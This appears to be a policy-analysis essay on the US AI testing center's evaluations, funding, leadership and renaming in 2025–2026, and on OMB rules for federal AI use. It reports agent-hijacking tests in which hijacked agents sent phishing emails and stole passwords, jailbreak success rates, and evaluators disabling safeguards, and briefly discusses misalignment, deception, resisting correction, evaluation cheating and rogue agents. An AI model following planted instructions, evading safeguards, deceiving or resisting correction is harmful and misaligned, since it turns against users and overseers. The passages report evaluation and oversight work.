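The center published its first large comparison in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, staff tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models (three from OpenAI, one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies.

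The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

The center also tested the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, by giving them malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When the center used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

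DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That finding matters to a government worried about foreign influence, but it falls outside the cyber, biological and chemical risks that Lutnick told the center to focus on.

There are good reasons to question the purpose of this work. Lutnick introduced the results with the claim that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". When a government wants domestic products to win and instructs a public laboratory to compare them with foreign ones, the laboratory is partly doing marketing. The comparison also cannot establish that the American models are safe enough. However, DeepSeek downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and a company choosing a model for its agents needs to know how easily an attacker could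 take over those agents.

Two later evaluations were less favorable to American industry than the first. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, rated the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on one set of mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40% on a cyber benchmark where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The center also found that the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

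The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 had a more careful design. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes a method borrowed from school testing, in which models are the students and benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The center chose the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fitted all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance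 of solving.

By this measure, DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The difference came partly from tests that were not public. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on a well-known science benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but it scored only 44% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

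The center committed to its benchmarks in advance, which counters the suspicion that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad, although outsiders cannot rerun the private ones. The center also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most cost-competitive comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Lutnick is unlikely to have asked for that result, so the center's political mandate did not dictate all its findings.

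In July 2026, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK institute, which had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. Cooperation with at least one ally therefore continued, although it was not on Lutnick's list. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test in which models tried to attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

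In a second test, on flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The leading American models did so on about 20 of 41 flaws. The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so these figures measure the models' ability rather than what an ordinary user could get from them. The public can also learn something about the dangers of American models from these figures, although the assessment was of a Chinese model.

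### Agreements with five companies and a chemistry benchmark

These publications cover only part of the testing. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center evaluate their models before release. That brought the number of participating companies to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The public record may therefore exaggerate how much time the center spent on China.

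The center had renegotiated the two older agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. NIST had described their purpose in 2024 as research on AI safety, but in 2026 it wrote about national security testing and understanding international competition. Much of the method stayed the same, as companies still gave access to models before release and received feedback that could help them improve their products. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so evaluators could see what the underlying model could do. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified facilities.

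Another project began before Lutnick's statement and continued through both renamings. In February 2025 the institute and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced a research partnership. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the idea came from contact with AISI when the institute was first established. The partnership produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

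DualChem consists of 600 chemistry questions selected by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge. It uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to carry out a synthesis, whereas older benchmarks mostly use plainly harmful requests. It is meant to measure "uplift", or how much a model helps novices beyond what they already know. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them.

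Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their judgement of risk often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

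Accuracy on a quiz does not prove that a novice could make a weapon. Scale also hopes to build similar tests in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in such tests being seen as important. Still, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and AISI would probably have done the same under its old name. The center has since drafted guidance on measuring uplift, with comments open until February 2027, according to NIST.

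### Continuity or a change of priorities

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the 2025 change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In his statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he credited support from both parties, industry and the public, and praised the focus on security flaws and model testing. In news coverage at the time, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* similarly described the main role as "more or less the same".

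Paulo Carvao of Harvard disagreed, calling the renaming "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities" (Carvao 2025). He thought the government was moving from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to a policy that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

Carson is right about the upper half of the table. Model testing, voluntary agreements and guidelines all continued, and the number of companies with testing agreements later grew from two to five, which strengthens his case. His argument depends on what counts as the "core" mission, because the institute's work on discrimination and fake images ended entirely. But Bloomberg Law had described the institute's primary focus in January 2025 as AI risks to public safety and national security, so most of its effort probably already went to the core Carson had in mind.

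Carvao's reading fits the lower half. Resisting foreign regulation and securing American dominance of standards are political goals that a safety institute would not normally have, and dropping the wider harms meant that fewer people's problems counted. But he goes too far in saying that competitiveness came above all else. A government that cared only about speed would have little reason to seek access to its own companies' models before release, or to keep testing whether they could help with chemical weapons.

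The institute's function seems to have lasted while its stated purpose changed. This gives some support to the idea that dropping the word "safety" made the institute easier to keep. It gives less support to the idea that neutral framing helped, because the work most clearly linked to national security survived best. The light burden on industry could explain the result equally well, since companies could decline to take part, whereas the reporting requirement had been mandatory.

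### Whether work on misalignment and loss of control continued

Misalignment and loss of control fit awkwardly into the new list. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop it. Biden's EO 14110 had included the evasion of human control through deception in its definition of a dangerous model. The announcement of AISI's founding did not name these risks, although its phrase "emerging AI risks" was broad enough to cover them.

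Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks" are not a complete list, but the phrase is less likely to cover loss of control, because that is hard to demonstrate before it happens. He did ask the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems and as a danger of using foreign software.

The published evaluations follow the same pattern. For instance, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered another Chinese model's general and cyber capabilities, its resistance to hijacking and its refusal of dangerous requests. It has no section on whether the model deceives its users or resists correction without being told to. The hijacking tests come closest, since a hijacked agent works against its user, but it does so on an outsider's instructions. The center has also published research on cheating in agent evaluations. This is closer to misalignment,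 because a model that exploits a loophole in a test is doing something the test's designers did not intend, but evaluators also need to catch cheating to get accurate scores.

AI safety came up again in 2026, in planning for accidents. The Action Plan had argued that the government should prepare for AI failures so that they do little damage to critical services. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented this task in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop in May, which drew more than 400 participants. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), summarises the resulting report, which covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions".

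In October, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The center has also recently published guidance on incidents during training and evaluation, before a model's public release.

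So the government again treats loss of control as a practical problem, as part of incident response. Responding to a rogue agent is different from testing beforehand whether a model is likely to become one, and none of the evaluations described here reports such a test. The center may have run such tests among the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026, most of which remain unpublished.

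## Whether the renamed center kept its money, leadership and independence

The center kept most of its tasks after June 2025, but it had little money for them and no secure leadership. It lost two directors in 2026, and the White House reportedly ordered it to stop publishing its model reviews. By that autumn it had another new name, and White House officials were directly involved in running it.

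### A small budget, partly borrowed

The first threat came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team Trump had set up to shrink the government. In early 2025 it was looking for jobs to eliminate across federal agencies. AISI narrowly escaped major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

The institute still had "safety" in its name at that point, so the new name cannot have saved it. Five days before Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Axios expected the institute to be renamed the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Either the leak was wrong or officials planned to keep the word "safety" and changed their minds within the week.

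Axios also suggested that the money the administration put into NIST would be a better sign of its priorities than a name. By that test, the center was a low priority. It had about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article that argues for a stronger center. Congress appropriated $10 million of this, and it usually has to renew such funding every year. The other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to government computer systems.

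Britain spends far more on its equivalent, the AI Security Institute. An Associated Press story from November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the American center's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the center's funding. The ratios differ because the first leaves out the loan, but they imply similar British budgets of about $80 million (eight times $10 million) and just under $90 million (six times $15 million). The British institute also has more than three times the staff, so it has up to twice as much money per person.

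Developers' reports suggest that the extra money helps the UK institute find more vulnerabilities. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American center. These reports may understate the center's work, since some of its testing is classified and developers may not publish everything it tells them. The center also has some highly regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

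The center's current staff size is unclear. It had about 30 staff in January 2025, and ABC News reports departures since then without giving a number.

OpenAI asked policymakers in 2026 to give the center more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for a bigger budget for the body that tests their products, and the request suggests that OpenAI did not find voluntary testing a burden. Several members of Congress also wanted to raise the budget, but in November the appropriation was still $10 million a year.

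### Burns, Fall and an acting director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he was still being hired when the department picked Fall. The Daily Signal, which published the article, corrected an earlier version that said Burns would leave the center. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign as director. According to Transformer, he was four days into the job.

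These versions are largely compatible, because someone in his first week can be on the payroll without yet being in charge. They differ more on who made the decision. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to "move in a different direction", while Transformer reports that the White House intervened to remove Burns. The department had an obvious interest in presenting the choice as its own.

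According to the Post, the White House would not let Burns run the testing laboratory because it had realised Burns used to work at Anthropic. Relations with the company were very bad at the time. Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security" in the dispute over military use of its models. Yet Mitchell also mentions a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's new model with strong hacking abilities.

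Burns would have been judging the models of his recent employer and its competitors, which is a reasonable ground for hesitating over his appointment. But none of these accounts attributes that concern to officials. Treating it as disqualifying would also rule out many of the people who know how to test advanced models, because a large share have worked for the companies that build them.

The Commerce Department confirmed in July that Fall had resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting head. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been sworn in as NIST director only on 30 June. In Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which called Fall the "next Director" and did not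 mention an interim role.

The department told Axios that it expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. More than three months later, in early November, the center still had no permanent director, so Raman had to run both the center and NIST while the administration argued over how to test advanced models.

### The reported halt to publication

On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while agencies carried out EO 14409, the AI and cybersecurity order Trump had signed a week earlier. Gizmodo's summary of the article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names only one of the officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

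The officials worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. A dispute over responsibilities also arose because some officials thought Trump had given a new group work that the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman did not directly address the reported pause and described Trump's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort".

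This was the second time in a few weeks that information about the center's work had become harder to find. In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer.

Republican Senator Ted Budd objected to the halt in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the administration to let the center continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He supported giving the NSA a role in testing, but argued that published findings help other researchers and the companies that build models. His main examples were the center's reports on DeepSeek, which he said help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese software.

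Later accounts described the halt as complete. In November, ABC News reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research" and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The center's publication record does not bear this out:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model |
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
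| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Chinese model |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities | Chinese model |
| October | Practices for handling AI incidents, with the NSA and others | Guidance |
| 24 November | Draft practices for measuring uplift | Guidance |

The first report after the news of the halt, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), came out 38 days later. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic researchers, gives the date of the GLM-5.3 report. The latest item is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

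The 11-week gap between the reports of 1 May and 17 July was not unusual. At least about four months had passed between the center's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The center also published more evaluations of Chinese models in the three months after the GLM-5.2 report than in the six months before the halt. Without the Journal's article, an outsider reading the center's website would have had little reason to suspect a halt.

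The reported order and this record could both be accurate if officials lifted the pause after a few weeks, perhaps partly because of Budd's letter, or if it never covered foreign models. The second explanation fits the pattern better, because none of the reports since June is mainly about an American model. It also weakens the official reason for the halt. The GLM-5.2 report states that the model's safeguards allow it to help build cyberattacks, and that its cyber abilities are close to those of an American model released in February 2026. Publishing this about a model that anyone can download seems inconsistent with a concern that such information is too dangerous to publish.

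But in 2025 the public had already lost something more important, the published results of tests on American models before their release. The center's list of publications includes one such test, which it ran jointly with the UK institute when it was still called AISI. It has published none since it was first renamed. The June order did not end this practice, though it may have prevented the center from resuming it.

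Congress has struggled to get explanations from the Commerce Department. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, and she set a deadline of 6 November (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covers the whole department and does not mention the center, but it gives little reason to think the department formally answered questions about the halt.

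### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

The center was renamed a second time mainly because of a change in terminology across the executive branch. In late September 2026, the White House unveiled an executive order that told the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

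On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues still used the center's old name. The next day, NIST updated *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page on its AI work that now carries the new term, and by 12 October news reports were calling the center CAISSI. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had announced the old name on 3 June 2025, so it lasted about 16 months, with the same administration and secretary in office throughout.

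Other agencies made the same change. The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, and the National Science Foundation calls itself a major funder of "SI research" in *Super Intelligence*. According to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), a State Department cable extended the wording to emails, speeches, websites and job titles. The department exempted historical records and legal language. It had to exempt statutes because a president cannot reword them.

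The new term is less neutral than the one it replaced. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that adopted the term in November, argues in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from spam filters to chess programs. He reserves "super intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways and may soon do so in every intellectual field. On this definition, the center's name now contains a strong claim about what AI can do, one that people worried about losing control of AI have made for years. Trump probably did not intend it that way, since he prefers the term and had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" two weeks before the order.

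The center's listed tasks stayed almost the same when "SI" replaced "AI" in its name, which suggests that the name is a poor guide to its work. NIST's consortium of outside groups kept the name AI Safety Consortium until the end of May 2026, almost a year after the same administration had removed "safety" from the institute's name. NIST then renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium "to reflect the group’s newly expanded goals", including the adoption of AI, according to The National (2026). Having "safety" in its name did not lead the administration to close the consortium, although it may have escaped notice because it mattered less.

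### The reporting line to the White House

On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made.

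Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official. That would have been around April, when Burns lost the directorship. If so, Cairncross already had a role in running the center when he reportedly helped halt its publications in June. Budd seems to have understood that Cairncross and Kratsios were in charge, since he addressed his letter to them and only copied Lutnick.

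By November, the White House had informally asked three senior officials at the center to report to one of its offices, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. It is unclear whether the three have formally moved. Losing them would be a considerable change for such a small center, particularly while it has no permanent director.

Critics fear that the White House will politicise the center's judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften findings that technology companies dislike. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The worry is reasonable, because the same officials would supervise the testing and decide what to do about the results. If a test showed that a model was dangerous but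 the president wanted it released, the center's staff would be reporting the result to officials who had a reason to ignore it.

The center was never very independent. Its director has no protection from dismissal, and Lutnick had used its first DeepSeek report to promote American AI. Staying in the Commerce Department would not have made it independent, though NIST's long tradition of publishing measurements gave the center some distance from politics.

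Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Events earlier in 2026 support the point about prominence, because the center's independence was of little use while decision-makers ignored it. The center had only a minor role in the government's decisions to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. Its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on a decision that the president's advisers were fighting over.

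The British institute shows that a testing body can have political access and still do its job. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still finds flaws that developers publicly acknowledge. But it has a much larger staff and budget than the renamed US center, so it loses less by lending one person to the head of government.

It is less clear that the center will get more money. The president can request funds or arrange loans, but Congress decides the appropriation, and there is no sign yet that the new arrangement has increased it. The center also may not gain the most from the White House's growing interest in AI. On 4 October Trump announced a separate "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*) and put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of coordinating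 AI policy.

### What the neutral name protected

The 2025 name probably helped the center most with Republicans. In his letter, Budd defended the center as a source of American leadership, useful research and warnings about Chinese software, without using the word "safety". That defense would have been more awkward for a body named after a Biden-era safety agenda. The benefit was probably modest, since Axios had described the institute as important to both parties before the name changed.

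The disputes of 2026 were about the center's director, publications and reporting line rather than the language of safety, so a neutral name could do little about them. According to the Post, Burns lost the job because of his former employer. Officials cited fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons as the reason for the halt to publication, and the White House said the new reporting line would improve coordination. Officials could make all three changes without asking Congress because no law set how the center's director was chosen, whether it had to publish its findings or whom it reported to.

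Security framing had a more mixed effect. Lutnick kept model testing in 2025 largely because he could present it as national security work. A year later, that rationale gave Cairncross and others a reason to restrict what the center published and control it more closely. Officials can tell a laboratory to keep its results secret if it looks for threats to national security, even though a laboratory that measures AI performance would normally be expected to publish them.

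## Rules for the government's own use of AI and the NIST risk framework

Federal agencies use AI to help review medical scans, match faces against databases and manage records. OMB, the White House budget office, issued rules for such uses in 2024 and replaced them in April 2025, as Trump had ordered in EO 14179. The 2024 rules were openly about risk, yet the replacements keep most of the same duties. The rules are therefore a more direct test of the effect of framing than the AI Safety Institute, whose backers mixed risk and neutral framing from the start.

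### What OMB kept and what it changed

The rules are memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to agency heads. The main Biden memo is M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). OMB added M-24-18, on buying AI, in September 2024. In 2025, the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It also replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, that year. None of the four memos covers national security systems.

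Officials presented the new memos as a break with earlier policy. The White House fact sheet, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, claims that they "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration". In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* takes the opposite view, and a comparison of the main provisions mostly supports it.

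| Provision | 2024 memos | 2025 memos |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | One in every agency, with duties that include managing risk and promoting equity | One in every agency, with duties that include promoting adoption and overseeing high-impact uses |
| AI governance board in the largest agencies | Deputy secretary chairs it; at least two meetings a year | Deputy secretary chairs it; no minimum number of meetings |
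| Public inventory of AI uses | Yearly, with plain-language descriptions | Yearly, with no plain-language rule |
| Minimum practices | Nine for all rights- or safety-impacting uses, plus six for rights-impacting ones | Seven for all high-impact uses |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides, case by case | Nearly identical wording |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
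| Deadline for the practices | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
| Contracts | Agencies had to revise existing contracts for sensitive uses by 1 December 2024 | Rules apply to new contracts and renewals from about October 2025 |

The change was smaller than the drop from 15 practices to seven suggests, because OMB merged several of them. Independent review, for example, became part of the impact assessment. The new deadline made more difference. The original deadline had passed seven weeks before Trump took office, so an agency that had missed it gained another 16 months.

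Under both M-24-10 and M-25-21, a chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

But OMB also made the practices easier to avoid without a waiver. It exempted pilots and relaxed the procedure for deciding that a use on its list of sensitive purposes is not actually sensitive. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could decide this, after a documented risk assessment. Since 2025, another official can decide it by sending the chief AI officer written documentation, though the agency must still publish a summary.

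The purchasing rules followed a similar course. In M-25-22, OMB kept the ban on vendors using an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's consent. It also kept protections against dependence on a single supplier, and told agencies to test products on data the vendor cannot see. It dropped provisions from M-24-18 on bias testing by vendors and on the accuracy of facial recognition across different groups, and added a policy of buying American AI. OMB had previously barred contracts that would stop agencies from disclosing test results, but it now protects only their right to disclose them "internally", which is a small reduction in openness.

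### How two categories became "high-impact" AI

M-24-10 defined two categories of sensitive AI. A use was rights-impacting if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation that had a legal or similarly significant effect on matters such as civil liberties, housing, credit or access to public services. A use was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets.

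M-25-21 has a single category, high-impact AI. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six groups of interests. These groups include most of what the two old definitions covered, but omit climate, the environment, and the explicit references to voting and elections.

OMB also shortened its list of uses it presumes to be sensitive. The new list omits detecting emotions, imitating someone's voice without consent, screening tenants, monitoring students and advising on child custody. These uses can still be high-impact under the general definition, but someone in the agency now has to identify them as such.

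The presumption also became harder to trigger. In 2024 it applied if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome in a listed area, but now the AI must be a principal basis for the decision. A risk score that a caseworker considers alongside several other documents might have met the old test but not the new one.

The merger did extend some protections. M-24-10 required an appeal process and public consultation only for rights-impacting uses. M-25-21 requires both for all high-impact uses, including those that affect safety but not rights, though only where appropriate.

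### One benefit claim under both sets of rules

If an agency uses a model to score disability claims and its staff normally refuse claims with low scores, the minimum practices apply under both OMB memos. OMB presumed this use to be rights-impacting in the 2024 memo and high-impact in the 2025 memo.

Much of the agency's work would be the same. Before using the model, the agency would have to test how well it was likely to work in practice and write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, expected benefits, data and possible harms. Someone who had not helped develop the model would have to review this work. Once the model was in use, the agency would have to monitor it and train the staff who relied on its scores. M-25-21 adds an analysis of costs and savings, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

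The memos differ on errors that affect some groups more than others. Imagine that the agency tests the model on 10,000 valid claims, 8,000 from younger people and 2,000 from older people. The model wrongly recommends refusing 4% of the younger people's claims and 9% of the older people's:

0.04 × 8,000 + 0.09 × 2,000 = 320 + 180 = 500

The overall error rate is 5%, which the agency might find acceptable, but older claimants are more than twice as likely to lose money they are owed. OMB's M-24-10 required agencies to check for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and to reduce any that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that made the government's treatment of people less equitable. M-25-21 requires the agency to describe any data on legally protected groups and its plans to prevent unlawful discrimination, but does not explicitly require it to compare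 error rates. A careful agency would compare them anyway, but one that reported only the 5% would probably still comply.

The change hurts the claimant more than it helps the agency. Under M-24-10, the agency had to notify people when its use of AI led to a decision against them, tell them how to contact the agency and explain any right to appeal. Where practicable, it also had to let them choose a human alternative to the model. Under M-25-21, it must still offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but it does not have to reveal that it used AI or let people opt out. A claimant who does not know about the model can appeal against the refusal but is unlikely to question the model's score. OMB kept notice and, where possible, a choice about taking part for pilot programs, even though these are exempt from the minimum practices.

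### What the statutes require

Congress had told OMB to write rules of this kind before Biden took office. The AI in Government Act, passed in December 2020, requires OMB to guide agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, recommend ways to remove barriers to its use, and identify best practices for addressing discrimination against legally protected groups. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 also required public inventories and directed OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with its guidance.

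The legal basis OMB cited for its main memo changed when Trump revoked EO 14110. In a footnote to M-24-10, OMB cited EO 14110 as well as statutes as directing it to publish the memo. OMB reused most of that footnote word for word in M-25-21, but removed EO 14110 and added that the 2020 Act "required the issuance of this memorandum".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, lists 94 AI requirements in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that applied across the government or affected all of it as of July 2025. They come from five statutes, six Trump executive orders and three OMB memos. GAO counted only requirements still in force, so the list excludes the 100 or more instructions in the revoked EO 14110, many of which were one-off tasks anyway.

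Of the 15 requirements GAO lists for OMB itself, nine come from statutes, five from the 2025 memos and one from Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI". The statutory duties include updating the guidance, requiring inventories, aligning contracts and training staff. The council of chief AI officers and the instructions for reporting waivers come only from M-25-21.

Several provisions survived without a clear statutory basis. M-24-10 cited EO 14110 as the source of the requirement for every agency to have a chief AI officer. OMB kept these posts after the order was revoked, though it could have dropped them. The 2020 Act, as GAO summarises it, does not prescribe the minimum practices either, so OMB had considerable freedom to weaken them.

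In March 2025, a coalition led by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025) asked OMB to keep two transparency rules, which required plain-language inventories and notices to people harmed by AI decisions. The coalition cited the 2022 statute and Trump's first-term policies, which the administration might recognise as its own commitments. OMB kept the inventories, which the statute required, but dropped the plain-language rule and the notices.

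Statutes do not guarantee prompt action either. In December 2023, GAO reported that OMB had not issued the guidance required by the 2020 Act. OMB issued it in March 2024, more than three years after Congress passed the Act but only five months after Biden signed EO 14110. The order therefore probably did more than the statute to produce the first memo, though the statute did more to ensure that it had a successor.

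### Compliance with the new memos

Agencies had to publish plans for complying with M-25-21 by the end of September 2025. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found about 20 plans, which differed only slightly from the previous year's. For nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies, it found neither a plan nor the AI strategy due at the same time. Two of the nine cited the government shutdown.

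The more important deadline was 3 April 2026, by which agencies had to apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had responded (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance section of its inventory for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had withdrawn four others from active use. The Labor Department reported full compliance, but it had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

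Other records were incomplete. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed an independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information on appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Together, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department relabelled three uses as not high-impact, which exempted those uses from the requirements. The three were a records system and two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the new labels may be correct.

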